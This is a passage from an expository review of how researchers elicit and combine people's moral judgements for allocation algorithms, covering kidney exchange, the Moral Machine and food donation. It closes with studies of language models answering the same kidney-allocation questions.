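| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many and kept changing their weights |

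"Unstable" here means only that a person was in the less stable half. The published formula for the second column adds up the scores between consecutive sessions. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who finished fewer sessions would look less stable than they were.

People with unstable judgements were harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's answers separately made 16 more mistakes per 100 predictions for people in the bottom row than for those in the top row. The gap was only 5 per 100 for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, but it did worse than the individual networks for every group.

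Better software could close only part of this gap. If someone gives their usual answer to a hard case 80% of the time and varies at random otherwise, no model can predict more than 80% of their answers to it. For the people in the bottom row, models trained on the first, third or fourth session also became less accurate over the sessions that followed, so a single survey of these people can start to go out of date within days.

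### Which changes are reflection and which are noise

If someone chose A last week and chooses B today, an algorithm could follow the earlier answer, the later one or some mixture. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right option depends on why the person's answer changed. A person can reasonably expect the new answer to count if they have thought harder about the case, but not if they were tired. Someone who has thought harder may also lose trust in a system that ignores their new answer.

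Answers alone often don't show whether a pattern in them reflects a person's moral views. People who narrowed their decisions down to fewer characteristics may have been saving effort after a hundred similar questions, in which case their early answers represent them better. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case their later answers do. People who kept using many characteristics may not yet have formed a settled view, or they may have thought each case deserved to be judged afresh.

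Response stability doesn't settle the matter either, because it ignores the order of the answers. Suppose two participants see a case ten times:

| | Answers in order | Response stability | Most frequent answer | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | A A A A A A A B B B | 0.7 | A | B |
| Second participant | A B A A A B A A B A | 0.7 | A | A |

The first participant looks like someone who changed their mind, and an algorithm that follows the most frequent answer would hold them to a view they have given up. The second looks undecided, so an algorithm that follows the latest answer would be choosing arbitrarily. Some statistical methods give recent answers more weight, which suits only the first participant, and others allow for random error, which suits only the second.

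In an earlier study, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all British, whether someone should cause one death to save five people in each of six situations. The participants judged the same situations again a week later. On average, 14% of the judgements had crossed from one side of the scale to the other, ranging from 8 to 20% across the situations.

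Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round and found that people who had reversed a judgement were more likely to reverse it again. If people had changed their minds for reasons, most of the new judgements should have lasted. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one situation after thinking about it or discussing it, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. Questionnaires measuring how reflective and open-minded people are did little to predict who would change. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) had found similar levels of stability for other kinds of moral question, and reasons did not easily explain the changes there either.

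This makes noise the more likely explanation for most short-term changes, though the evidence comes from stylised dilemmas, not kidney allocation. People can also be wrong about why they changed their judgements. The surveys themselves may cause some of the instability, if participants take an imaginary death less seriously than a real one.

People may often have no settled preference for a survey to find. *Moral Preference Reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgements can fully reverse when researchers change the task, and concludes that people sometimes construct them on the spot. If so, repeating a question would only show how consistently people answer when asked that way.

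Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that this instability is a reason for scepticism. Two incompatible judgements about the same act can't both be right, and without an independent way to tell which one is, we have little reason to trust either. They also argue that the standard of reliability should rise with the stakes, just as we expect an aeroplane to be more reliable than a skateboard. However, 46% of their participants never reversed a judgement between the first two rounds.

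Pooling many people's answers reduces the effect of random changes in judgement, as it does with individual mistakes, so an exchange that only ranks types of patient may still get the order right. Suppose 60% of people favour A, and everyone gives the opposite of their real view 20% of the time. The survey will then show about 56% for A (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), a smaller majority than the true one but still in the right order. Pooling would not remove changes that most people share, such as falling back on age when tired.

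### Asking more than once

The simplest remedy is to repeat the questions, as Boerstler and colleagues advise. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) do this in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*. They argue that answers collected over two weeks are more likely to reflect deeply held views than passing ones. They record how often each participant chose the same patient when a case was repeated, and use this figure as an input to a model that predicts the whole group's choices.

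Sheraz and colleagues tested the stability figure on two sets of survey records, from 30 and 80 people, with three kinds of machine learning. Adding the figure raised accuracy in four of the six comparisons and lowered it in the other two, always by less than one percentage point. In the best case for the first set, accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.7%. They call the results somewhat mixed. Models of individuals, with no stability figure, beat both group models in five of the six comparisons.

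Accuracy is an odd test for this proposal, though, because the model is rewarded for predicting every answer, including the temporary ones that the method is supposed to discount. A better argument for repeating questions is that it helps to identify a person's usual view. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time and the exceptions are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%.

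Many people drop out of repeated surveys. In the five-session study, only 132 people gave valid answers in every session. Researchers could save effort by repeating only the close cases, where nearly all the changes occur. They could also ask people who contradict themselves to explain why, in line with Keswani and colleagues' call for data on reasons as well as choices. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed revised their opinions once they had to defend them.

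After the fifth session, participants rated how much each characteristic had influenced their choices. An appendix by Keswani and colleagues shows that these ratings differed most from what the choices implied among the people with the most stable answers. These people seem to have relied on only a few characteristics while naming more as important. The differences between groups were only just significant, but they are a reason not to treat a person's own explanation as the correct one.

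### When people may toss a coin

Participants in the repeated surveys had to pick a patient, so some of those who changed their answers may never have had a preference.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked about 120 Mechanical Turk workers to judge 15 pairs of kidney patients described by age, drinking and number of young dependents. Half of the workers had to choose a patient, while the others could also answer that a coin toss should decide. The second group chose the coin toss 30% of the time.

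Researchers usually assume that an undecided person sees the two patients as equal. They can then either ignore the coin-toss answers or count each one as half a vote for each patient. If the assumption were right, either method should give about the same result as forcing everyone to choose. The table shows the total votes for the less popular patient in each of the 15 pairs, added together.

| How people answered | Votes for the less popular patient |
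|---|---|
| Everyone had to choose | 16.6% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers ignored | 11.3% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers split in half | 22.7% |

Neither method reproduces the forced result, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. If the people willing to choose answered the same way in both groups, those who wanted a coin toss would have split about 71 to 29 in favour of the more popular patient when forced to choose. This suggests that they leaned towards one patient but still preferred not to choose.

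Surveys that force people to choose can make agreement look stronger than it is. For one pair of patients, 54 of 60 people picked the same patient when they had to choose. When people could toss a coin instead, 35 of 62 did so and only 22 picked that patient.

Philosophers have mostly discussed coin tosses for dilemmas in which the two sides are equal, as when a parent can save only one of two children. Many accept a coin toss there. The survey shows that people also want one when the sides differ.

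### Why people might decline to choose

McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations from psychology, philosophy and economics into models. Each model gives patient A a value $u_A$ and patient B a value $u_B$, found by adding up weighted characteristics, and then gives a score to each possible answer. If the reason for indecision is that the patients are too similar, the scores are

$$S_A = u_A - u_B, \qquad S_B = u_B - u_A, \qquad S_{\text{coin}} = \lambda,$$

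where $\lambda$ is a threshold that differs from person to person. The chance of a coin toss is then

$$P(\text{coin}) = \frac{e^{S_{\text{coin}}}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B} + e^{S_{\text{coin}}}}.$$

With a threshold of 1 and values of 3 for A and 2.5 for B, the person asks for a coin toss 55% of the time, picks A 33% of the time and picks B 12% of the time. If A's value rises to 4.5, the person asks for a coin toss 27% of the time and picks A 72% of the time.

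The other models change the score for the coin, and some also change the scores for the patients. In two of them, the person declines when neither patient seems deserving enough, or when both seem very deserving. In the conflict model, the person declines unless one patient is better on every characteristic by a sufficient margin. For completeness, the researchers also included a model in which the person declines when the patients are very different, though this seems to make little sense.

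They tested the models on a second survey with 40 random pairs per person. After exclusions, each group had 132 people, and the researchers dropped another 26 who could have tossed a coin but never did. They fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. The table shows how many people each model fitted best.

| Model | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced to choose (132 people) |
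|---|---|---|
| Patients too similar | 29 | 26 |
| Patients too different | 11 | 31 |
| Neither deserving enough | 8 | 1 |
| Both very deserving | 22 | 1 |
| Conflicting considerations | 0 | 2 |
| Standard fixed weights | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

No explanation fits everyone. Of the five explanations, similarity does best when people can toss a coin, followed by the idea that both patients are very deserving. The neural network is the best model for more people than any other, but it doesn't explain why they decline to choose. It also predicted worse than random guessing for the typical person who could toss a coin.

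The models had only 20 answers per person to learn from, so the evidence about any one person is limited. For the typical person, the similarity model gave the actual answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The "too different" model did well among people who had to choose, which is another reason for caution. McElfresh and colleagues can't explain this result, and they acknowledge that their modelling assumptions may be wrong.

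The conflict model's failure is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that conflict between considerations makes decisions harder. The model's rule is extreme, since a single characteristic in the other patient's favour can be enough to prevent a choice, and the researchers present it as only one possible version. In the study of 404 people, answers changed more often on cases with more trade-offs, so such conflict does make some decisions harder.

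The five models leave out two other motives for answering "flip a coin". Some people may not want to be responsible for a stranger's death, which psychologists describe as a reluctance to play God. Others may have firmly decided that chance is the fairest way to choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offers language models the same option and also tests other wordings, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney".

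### What indecision means for tie-breaking

If 54 of 60 people pick one patient when forced to choose between two, the Bradley-Terry model gives that patient nine times the other's score. Freedman and colleagues' tie-breaking rule then selects the higher-scoring patient every time the two compete for the last place in a plan. But most people who had the option of giving both patients an equal chance preferred to do that.

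McElfresh and colleagues describe a simpler case they saw throughout their studies. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most would rather toss a coin. A survey that forces a choice is arguably biased against the heavier drinker, because it lets a difference that most people would overlook decide who gets the kidney.

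An exchange could respond by drawing lots whenever two patients' scores are close. This would suit people who decline because the patients are too similar, and exchanges already have formal lottery rules they could use. It would only sometimes suit people who decline because both patients seem very deserving, since two deserving patients can have scores that are far apart. People who want to avoid responsibility may not need a lottery, because they might be content to let a committee decide or to have the exchange count only the answers of people who were willing to choose.

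Weights also cannot represent a threshold below which differences do not count. Suppose people want a coin toss when two patients differ by one drink a week but not when they differ by four. Patients with three and four drinks must then have equal weight, as must those with four and five, and so on up to seven. This gives the patients with three and seven drinks equal weight, although the patient with three should come first. The exchange has to either compare patients pair by pair, which is awkward when it chooses between whole plans, or draw a line somewhere and treat two nearly identical patients differently.

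How an exchange counts undecided people can also change which patient wins. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of 16 voters who choose X over Y by 10 to 6 when they have to pick. When they are allowed to decline, 4 vote for X, 5 vote for Y and 7 decline. If each of the 7 counts as half a vote for each side, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5. But if the nine who still chose voted the same way both times, 6 of the 7 who declined had chosen X when they had to pick.

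## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

A kidney exchange needs one set of priorities, but even people with settled views disagree. Respondents in the survey by Freedman and colleagues, for example, disagreed about whether a young heavy drinker should get a kidney before a healthy 70-year-old.

Researchers have four main ways to get a decision from such answers. They can pool everyone's answers and fit one model, as Freedman and colleagues did. They can fit a model to each person's answers, then either average the models or have them vote on each case. Or they can pick one person at random and follow that person's view.

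### Three groups and three winners

Suppose 100 people judge three patients, Ada, Ben and Cora, who could all use the same kidney. The people fall into three groups, and a model of each group scores each patient out of 10.

| Group | People | Ada | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Everyone compares all three pairs and always chooses the patient with more points. Ada beats both Ben and Cora by 55 to 45, and Ben beats Cora by 85 to 15. In total, Ben wins 130 comparisons, Ada 110 and Cora 60. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers therefore puts Ben first, with a score of 1.00 against 0.75 for Ada and 0.37 for Cora. It predicts that Ben would beat Ada 57% of the time, although 55% of the people chose Ada.

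If each person's model counts as one vote for the patient it ranks first, Ada wins with 55 votes. Averaging the points gives Ada 5.5, Ben 8.1 and Cora 8.6, so Cora gets the kidney although she is nobody's first choice. A random draw gives the kidney to Ada 55% of the time and to Ben 45%.

Each choice can be justified, since more people put Ada first than any other patient, Ben wins the most head-to-head comparisons, and Cora has the highest average score because everyone rates her highly. But averaging makes sense only if 9 points from one group mean the same as 9 from another, and we can't establish that from people's choices between patients.

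The voting rule also matters. Under the Borda count, each voter gives a patient one point for every patient ranked lower. Ben wins with 130 points to Ada's 110 and Cora's 60. These totals match the pooled comparisons because a patient's Borda score is the number of comparisons that patient wins. The Bradley-Terry model also ranks patients by number of wins when everyone judges every pair. Respondents in the kidney survey did, so the survey's pooled scores rank the eight profiles in the same order as a Borda count would.

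An awkward side effect of the Borda count is that the departure of a patient who was not going to get the kidney can change who does. If Cora leaves the pool, Ada beats Ben by 55 to 45 and gets the kidney instead of Ben.

### A million voters and one average

Visitors to the Moral Machine website choose which of two groups of people and animals should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 visitors, to build a system that could make such decisions itself. The system would act only if the car had no technical way to avoid the accident and the law did not settle what to do.

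The method has four steps, the first of which is to collect people's choices. The researchers describe each outcome by 22 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, doctors and dogs.

They then fit a model to each visitor. It assumes that the value visitor $i$ sees in an outcome $x$ varies from one moment to the next around an average of $\beta_i \cdot x$, the weighted sum of its features. The chance that the visitor prefers $x$ to $z$ is

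$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the two outcomes have the same average value.

The third step averages all the visitors' weights into one set, $\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \beta_i$, because there is no time to run a million models when a car is in an emergency. The last step uses the averaged model to produce rankings of the available outcomes and combines them with a voting rule.

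Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters at this point, provided the rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking. Every such rule puts the outcome with the highest $\bar\beta \cdot x$ first, or at least tied for first. This is because if $x$ has a higher average value than $z$, any ranking with $x$ above $z$ is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped, so no such rule can place $z$ ahead of $x$. The car therefore only has to add up the weighted features. With the Borda count, removing a losing option also can't change the winner, which avoids the problem that Cora's departure caused.

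The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it applies after the averaging, which has already removed the disagreement that makes voting rules give different answers. In the kidney example, every one of these rules would choose Cora when applied to the averaged points. Averaging also gives more influence to visitors who answer consistently, because this model represents more predictable answers with larger weights.

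To see how much the averaging loses, the researchers compared its decisions with a Borda count over rankings drawn from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten. Averaging therefore changes few decisions, but the individual models may misrepresent the visitors' preferences, since each visitor answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with 20 voters and ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per person produced the right group decision 84% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92%.

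Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. They are less sure which features to use, and ask whether gender and profession should help decide who dies. Collecting votes on an open website also raises concerns about who is voting. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends their method to other ways of defining when one option is better than another, including majority preference. It adds that people should gain nothing by lying about their preferences or voting several times.

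### Which voting rules tolerate wrong predictions

If a decision can wait a few seconds, each person's model can predict how that person would rank the options, and a voting rule can combine the predicted rankings directly. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) study this approach in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. Because some predictions will be wrong, they look for voting rules that would probably give the same result as people's true rankings.

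They assume that errors follow the Mallows model, a standard way to describe noisy rankings. If a person's true ranking is $\sigma^*$, the chance of predicting the ranking $\sigma$ is

$$P(\sigma) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}}{Z}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by the noise level $\phi$, which lies between 0 and 1, so the model swaps neighbours in a ranking much more often than options far apart.

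Errors of this kind can reverse a majority. Suppose 100 people rank ten options, and 55 of them put X first and Y second, while the other 45 put Y first and X last. If the predictions swap X and Y for one in five of X's supporters, the 55 to 45 majority for X becomes a predicted majority of 56 to 44 for Y. Almost no errors turn Y's supporters into predicted supporters of X, because they place the two at opposite ends of the list. More voters would not help, since the predictions would still be wrong for the same share of X's supporters.

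Kahng and colleagues used a case like this to prove that a rule is vulnerable if it follows the majority on every pair of options whenever the majorities don't form a cycle. One such rule is Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many others they beat.

The Borda scores hardly change in the same example. With the true rankings, Y has 845 points and X has 495. Each wrong swap takes one point from X and gives it to Y, so after 11 swaps the scores are 856 and 484. Kahng and colleagues proved that if one option leads another by a wide enough margin in average Borda score, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, no reversals occurred when $\phi$ was 0.3 or lower. At 0.9, reversals were common between options with similar scores but quickly became rarer as the gap widened.

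In the example, the Borda count picks Y with or without the errors, although most people prefer X. A rule can be robust to errors and still give a result that many people would call wrong, so robustness is an argument for the Borda count only if one already accepts what it measures.

Later theory partly supports the preference for Borda. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectures that the Borda count best preserves a result when random errors corrupt the votes, among fair rules that never elect an option that would lose head to head against every rival. His partial result covers elections with three candidates in which the corrupted votes bear almost no relation to the originals.

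*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) uses a different test: how many times more total benefit the best option could offer than the one the rule selects. For both Borda and Copeland, this ratio is at most

$$\beta \, \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that votes follow people's true benefits more closely. At $\beta = 3$ the bound is about 3.3. The bound for Borda is close to the best possible, but it gives no reason to prefer Borda to Copeland.

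### Sharing out donated food

Kahng and colleagues developed their theory for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, sometimes handling more than 100 donations a day. They often chose for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but it can leave poorer areas with less because donors are often in wealthier ones.

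For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building an algorithm for allocating food donations with the people involved in them. They recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The questions described travel time, the organisation's size, its clients' poverty, income and access to food, its recent donations and the type of food on offer.

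Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rules and then answered more questions. This gave each person two models, one learned from their answers and one made of their own rules. The researchers showed them both models, unlabelled, along with the cases where the two disagreed. Of the 15 who finished, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. One man kept his own rules even though they predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles, and he did not trust his case-by-case choices. Another participant had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing his rules that size should not matter.

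For each donation, all 23 models rank the possible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. The participants set the weights of the four groups themselves, and all but one thought the groups should have unequal influence.

| Group | Share of the vote | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
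| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

A staff member therefore had as much influence as five recipient organisations. Participants justified this by the staff's knowledge of the whole operation, and even donors gave their own group the lowest weight or tied it for lowest. But the staff, who had the most votes, had also made the decisions that produced the uneven distribution.

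Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018, comparing its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
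| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave an index of 32, so the algorithm came fairly close to an even spread while favouring poorer areas and shortening the drives. This is strong evidence that the dispatchers' usual choices could be improved on, but weaker evidence for voting, because the study did not test a single pooled model or a simple formula written by the staff, and either might have done as well. The test also used past records, so no organisation could turn a donation down.

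Participants generally thought the algorithm was fair because so many people had shaped it. They also liked that a dispatcher would make the final choice from its top 12 recommendations. Staff had expected volunteers to care most about driving time, but the separate models showed that several cared as much about need. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, a disagreement that a pooled model would have hidden.

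The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them, partly because the charity had no contact details for clients. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to recruiting volunteers. A kidney exchange that copied the method would have to decide how many votes to give patients, donors and surgeons. Judging by the food project, existing authority would strongly influence that decision.

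### Drawing a view at random

Pooling, averaging and voting can all produce a system that never acts on a minority's view. Freedman tried to avoid this in kidney exchange by keeping the variation in people's answers. She fitted a model from economics, originally used to study demand for products such as cars, to the answers of the same 289 respondents. She assumed that people's weights for age, drinking and cancer follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The covariance describes how much people differ and which priorities tend to go together.

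Whenever a new pair $u$ joins the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights $\beta_u$ from this distribution. An arrow from $u$'s donor to the patient in pair $v$ then gets the weight

$$w_{uv} = x_v \cdot \beta_u + \varepsilon_{uv},$$

where $x_v$ records whether the patient is 30, drinks rarely and has no cancer, and $\varepsilon_{uv}$ is random error. The draw represents someone from the surveyed population, and has nothing to do with the views of the donor in the pair. As in the earlier study, the weights only break ties.

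Freedman compared this with the earlier single set of scores and with equal weights in 50 five-year simulations. She measured the rank of each recipient's profile, from 1 (best) to 8, in the ordering drawn for the donor's pair.

| Weights | Median of the average ranks |
|---|---|
| Equal for everyone | 4.06 |
| One set of scores | 3.66 |
| Drawn from the distribution | 3.24 |

All three versions matched about 62% of patients. Using single scores instead of equal weights improved the rank, and drawing the weights improved it by about the same amount again. With the single scores, the exchange almost always matched young, healthy patients who rarely drank. With drawn weights, it matched these patients less often and patients with less popular profiles more often, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

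The improvement in rank is partly due to how it was tested, since the algorithm uses the drawn orderings to choose recipients and is then scored on the same orderings. Asking a new group of people whether they preferred the resulting allocations would provide better evidence. The smaller gap between profiles is the firmer result because it does not depend on this measure.

Another drawback of drawing views at random is that two patients with the same characteristics can get different results, because the algorithm drew different weights for the donors who could help them. A defender can reply that each view gets its share over thousands of matches, and that an exchange that breaks ties arbitrarily is hardly more consistent.

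### How averaging can override a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how the averaging step in the Moral Machine system affects a minority. Its model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. The model represents each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. The angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree, and the average points somewhere between the two arrows.

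One might expect a minority of 30% to win 30% of the disputed cases, but it always wins fewer. If the angle between the groups is $\theta$ and the minority's share is $\alpha$, then the average lies at an angle $\delta$ from the majority's weights, where

$$\tan \delta = \frac{\alpha \sin\theta}{1 - \alpha + \alpha\cos\theta},$$

and the minority wins a share $\delta/\theta$ of the disputes. This assumes that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction.

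| Angle between the groups | Cases they dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority's share falls as the disagreement grows, so averaging protects people least when they have most to lose from being outvoted.

Averaging also gives people a reason to misreport their views. Suppose 70% of people care only about the years a patient would gain and 30% care only about how long the patient has waited, with both measured on comparable scales. If everyone is honest, the average weights are 0.7 for years gained and 0.3 for waiting. But the majority could claim that waiting should count against a patient, reporting weights of 0.90 for years gained and −0.43 for waiting. The two groups' weights for waiting then cancel, and the majority gets its way whenever the groups disagree. The minority can't respond by exaggerating,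 because it already puts all its weight on waiting.

Neither group can now do better by changing its answers, a situation game theorists call an equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium where each group settles on one set of answers. When the groups are almost opposed and similar in size, no such equilibrium exists, and each group always has a reason to change its answers again. Feffer and colleagues argue that the members of a group don't need to conspire, because every member who knows the groups' sizes and the direction of the average has the same incentive.

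Voting doesn't remove the problem. In the example with Ada, the 40 people in group 1 could pretend to rank Ben last. His Borda score would fall from 130 to 90, and their favourite, Ada, would win with 110.

*WeBuildAI* argues in reply that nobody could work out how to benefit from lying, because each person's model affects so many unpredictable decisions. This is plausible for a volunteer who wants a particular pantry to get more bread, and for an anonymous visitor to a website. It is less convincing for a transplant hospital with many older patients, which could expect to gain over the years from any weight that favoured those patients.

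Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. The first takes the median of people's weights for each characteristic. No individual can gain by lying under this rule, but in their two-group model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The second picks one person at random and uses that person's weights. The minority then wins disputes in proportion to its size, on average, and nobody has a reason to lie, since a person's answers count only if that person is picked. Economists have called this rule unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't picked. Freedman's method is similar, but she draws from a distribution fitted to everyone's answers, so one person's false answers could still shift the weights derived from other people's views.

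### Unanimity and majority

Another way to judge these methods is to check which axioms, or conditions that any fair method should meet, each one can break. One axiom, which economists call Pareto efficiency, is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the result should rank the preferred option higher. A second is that the result should follow the majority on every pair of options when the majorities don't form a cycle. A third, monotonicity, is that moving an option up someone's ranking should never lower it in the result.

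The pooled model of Ada, Ben and Cora violates the majority axiom, because most people prefer Ada to Ben but the model ranks Ben first. In 2020, Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Ariel Procaccia proved that this can happen with a broad class of models fitted in the usual way, although these models preserve unanimous preferences when each option has its own score.

Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that unanimity can also fail when a model has to build its scores from characteristics. Suppose 60% of people always favour the younger patient and 40% the older one, but everyone agrees that if two patients are the same age, the one who has waited longer should come first. A survey asks two questions. In the first, one patient is 10 years younger and both have waited equally long, and 60% choose the younger. In the second, one patient is 40 years younger and has also waited two years longer,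 and again 60% choose the younger.

Under a pooled Bradley-Terry model, a larger age gap should produce a larger majority. The majority in the second question is no larger, so the model fits a negative weight to the only other difference, the younger patient's longer wait. The fitted weights are 0.04 for each year younger and −0.61 for each year waited. An exchange that used them would put the patient who has waited longer last, against the wishes of every respondent.

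Asking more questions, including some about patients of the same age, might correct this case but would not solve the problem in general. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation in which voters from groups with different priorities compared every pair of options up to 2,000 times. It tested a pooled model against a rule that ranks options by their majority wins and directly enforces unanimous preferences. The rule respected unanimity in every run, as its design guarantees, but the pooled model did not.

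*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) similarly writes the axioms into the fitting problem as constraints. Its first version respects unanimous preferences and follows majorities that don't form a cycle, but it can fail to rank first an option that beats every rival if those rivals form a cycle among themselves. The second version always ranks such an option first. An exchange could use this kind of fitting without changing its survey, and doing so would at least rule out results like the negative weight for waiting.

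However, a rule can meet the axioms without protecting a minority. In the same economics simulation, the top-ranked option was equally bad for the worst-off group under both methods. A rule that follows the majority on every pair of options can satisfy the majority axiom even if the same group loses every time.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which is about AI systems trained on human preferences, also requires proportionality. Its method gives each option a probability that reflects the share of people who hold the matching view, and it restates monotonicity and Pareto efficiency as conditions on these probabilities. A lottery exactly proportional to first choices would give Ada a 55% chance of the kidney, Ben 45% and Cora zero. Ben's supporters would no longer lose every time, but Cora would never get the kidney, even though all 100 people rated her at 8 or more.

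## Language models judging the same cases

Surveying the same people for two weeks is slow, and nobody can judge thousands of pairs of patients. A language model, software trained on huge amounts of human writing, can answer that many questions in an afternoon at little cost. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) cites studies in which models stood in for voters and survey respondents. The main worries it lists are that a small change in wording can change a model's answers and that models exaggerate majority views. Doctors and patients already consult models about medical decisions, so it matters how closely the models' choices resemble people's, even if no kidney exchange ever uses a model.

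### Nine models and fourteen pairs of patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (posted in May 2025, revised in 2026), John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce gave nine language models the questions from three earlier surveys of people. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

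The first test used 14 fixed pairs of patients from the coin-toss survey by McElfresh and colleagues. The survey described patients by age, drinking and number of dependents. Nine pairs differed in one characteristic and five in more than one. Each model judged all 14 pairs 60 times.

The models generally agreed with most people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but agreed with them less about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but departed from people's choices when age or drinking also differed.

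People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. The published figures for the models run from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with Gemini 1.5 Pro missing. These figures show how much a model repeats itself, which is different from how often it agrees with people. For seven of the eight models listed, the detailed results show that they count departures from the model's own usual choice. A model that always picked the patient most people rejected would score zero. (The eighth, GPT-4o, is listed at 3.0%, but its detailed answers imply about 0.1%.)

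Some choices also depended on the order of the pairs or of the patients within them. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preferred patient in 43% of the pairs when the pairs came in a different order, and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 36% when the two patients swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its choice. Nearly all the reversals involved patients with different numbers of dependents.

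Another check varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Six models seem to reverse their choice in the same two pairs at the lowest and highest temperatures, but not at the middle one. Someone almost certainly swapped the results for those two pairs, because swapping them back makes the six models' choices agree at all three temperatures.

### When one characteristic decides everything

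In the second test, each model judged each of the 28 pairs from Freedman and colleagues' survey 30 times. All nine models put the same two profiles at the top and the same two at the bottom as people did, but they differed over the four in the middle. The table shows how often each of these profiles won its comparisons.

| Profile | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
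| 30, frequent drinking, healthy | 63% | 60% | 57% | 72% | 43% |
| 70, rare drinking, healthy | 56% | 58% | 72% | 47% | 68% |
| 30, frequent drinking, cancer | 44% | 42% | 29% | 53% | 34% |
| 70, rare drinking, cancer | 36% | 41% | 43% | 31% | 51% |

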